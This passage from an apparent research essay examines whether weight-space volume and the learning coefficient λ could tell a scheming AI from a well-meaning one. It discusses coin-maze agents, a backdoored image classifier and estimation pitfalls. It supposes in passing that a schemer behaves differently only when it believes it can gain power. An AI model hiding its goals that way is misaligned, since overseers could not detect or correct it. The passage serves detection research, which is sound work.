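Murfet speculated that such a preference might be reflected in real networks by backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when another head fails. A goal with a longer description could therefore have the lower λ if its implementation was more robust. *Simple versus Short* also urges caution about arguments from inductive bias. Even if we could reliably find the shortest descriptions of a schemer and of a well-meaning AI, we couldn't tell from those descriptions which has more volume.

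### What a real comparison needs

A comparison needs networks whose goals researchers already know. The maze agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* would be better candidates than a pair of agents trained with the coin at the end and with the coin moved around. The maze agents shared a training procedure but differed in their preferences, so researchers could also check whether the preferences with more volume appeared more often. In the coin pair, the second agent would have had to satisfy extra constraints, which can shrink its volume whatever its goal.

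Scherlis and Belrose came close to this comparison when they found a smaller volume for a poisoned image classifier than for a normal one. They hope volume estimates can eventually help detect scheming, backdoors (hidden behaviors that a specific input triggers) and other unwanted behavior. But the poisoned network had learned an additional task, whereas an agent that runs past the coin may have learned less than one that looks for it, so the first agent's volume may be larger.

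The comparison also requires inputs on which the goals lead to different behavior. One option is to define a neighborhood by KL divergence from the trained network's outputs on training levels and on levels with a moved coin. For the simplified agent with weight s, this would recover the correct shares of 31% and 69%, because all values of s on the same side of 0.5 give the same behavior.

This neighborhood would be too narrow for more complex agents, because two agents can both seek the coin but take different routes, which puts them in different KL neighborhoods. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to seek the coin, each with a volume of 1, and one way to seek the end, with a volume of 100. Comparing one network of each kind favors the end by 100 to 1, although coin-seeking networks fill ten times as much volume in total.

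The mix of inputs matters too. If only 1% of the inputs have a moved coin, the average divergence can be 0.01 nats even when the divergence on each of those inputs is 1 nat. Separate limits for levels with and without a moved coin would prevent this. Suitable inputs are hard to find for a schemer, because it might behave differently only when it believed it could gain power. Researchers would have to present that opportunity convincingly.

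A more direct approach is to estimate what share of the networks with low training loss pass a test for each goal. Researchers could run the sampler that estimates λ, using only the training loss, and test each sampled network on levels with a moved coin. This would allow different routes to the coin and wouldn't impose constraints that training doesn't. But the sampler would have to run for a long time because free weights drift slowly, and it would miss separate solutions it couldn't reach.

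If the goals do form separate solutions, the comparison has to include their constant terms, which can outweigh a λ difference of 5 at a million examples. Thermodynamic integration includes these terms in principle. Researchers would also have to estimate how many separate solutions each goal has, because measuring one neighborhood gives no information about the others.

Finally, the errors in the estimates have to be smaller than the difference between the goals. If λ is about 1,000, detecting a difference of 5 requires errors well below 0.5%. Volume estimates need even smaller relative errors, because an advantage of 10³⁰ to 1 would change the exponent of the estimate for Pythia 31M by less than one part in ten million. Errors that affect both networks equally would cancel, but some errors depend on chance. When Scherlis and Belrose measured their normal image classifier in plain random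 directions, a single unusual direction dominated the estimate.
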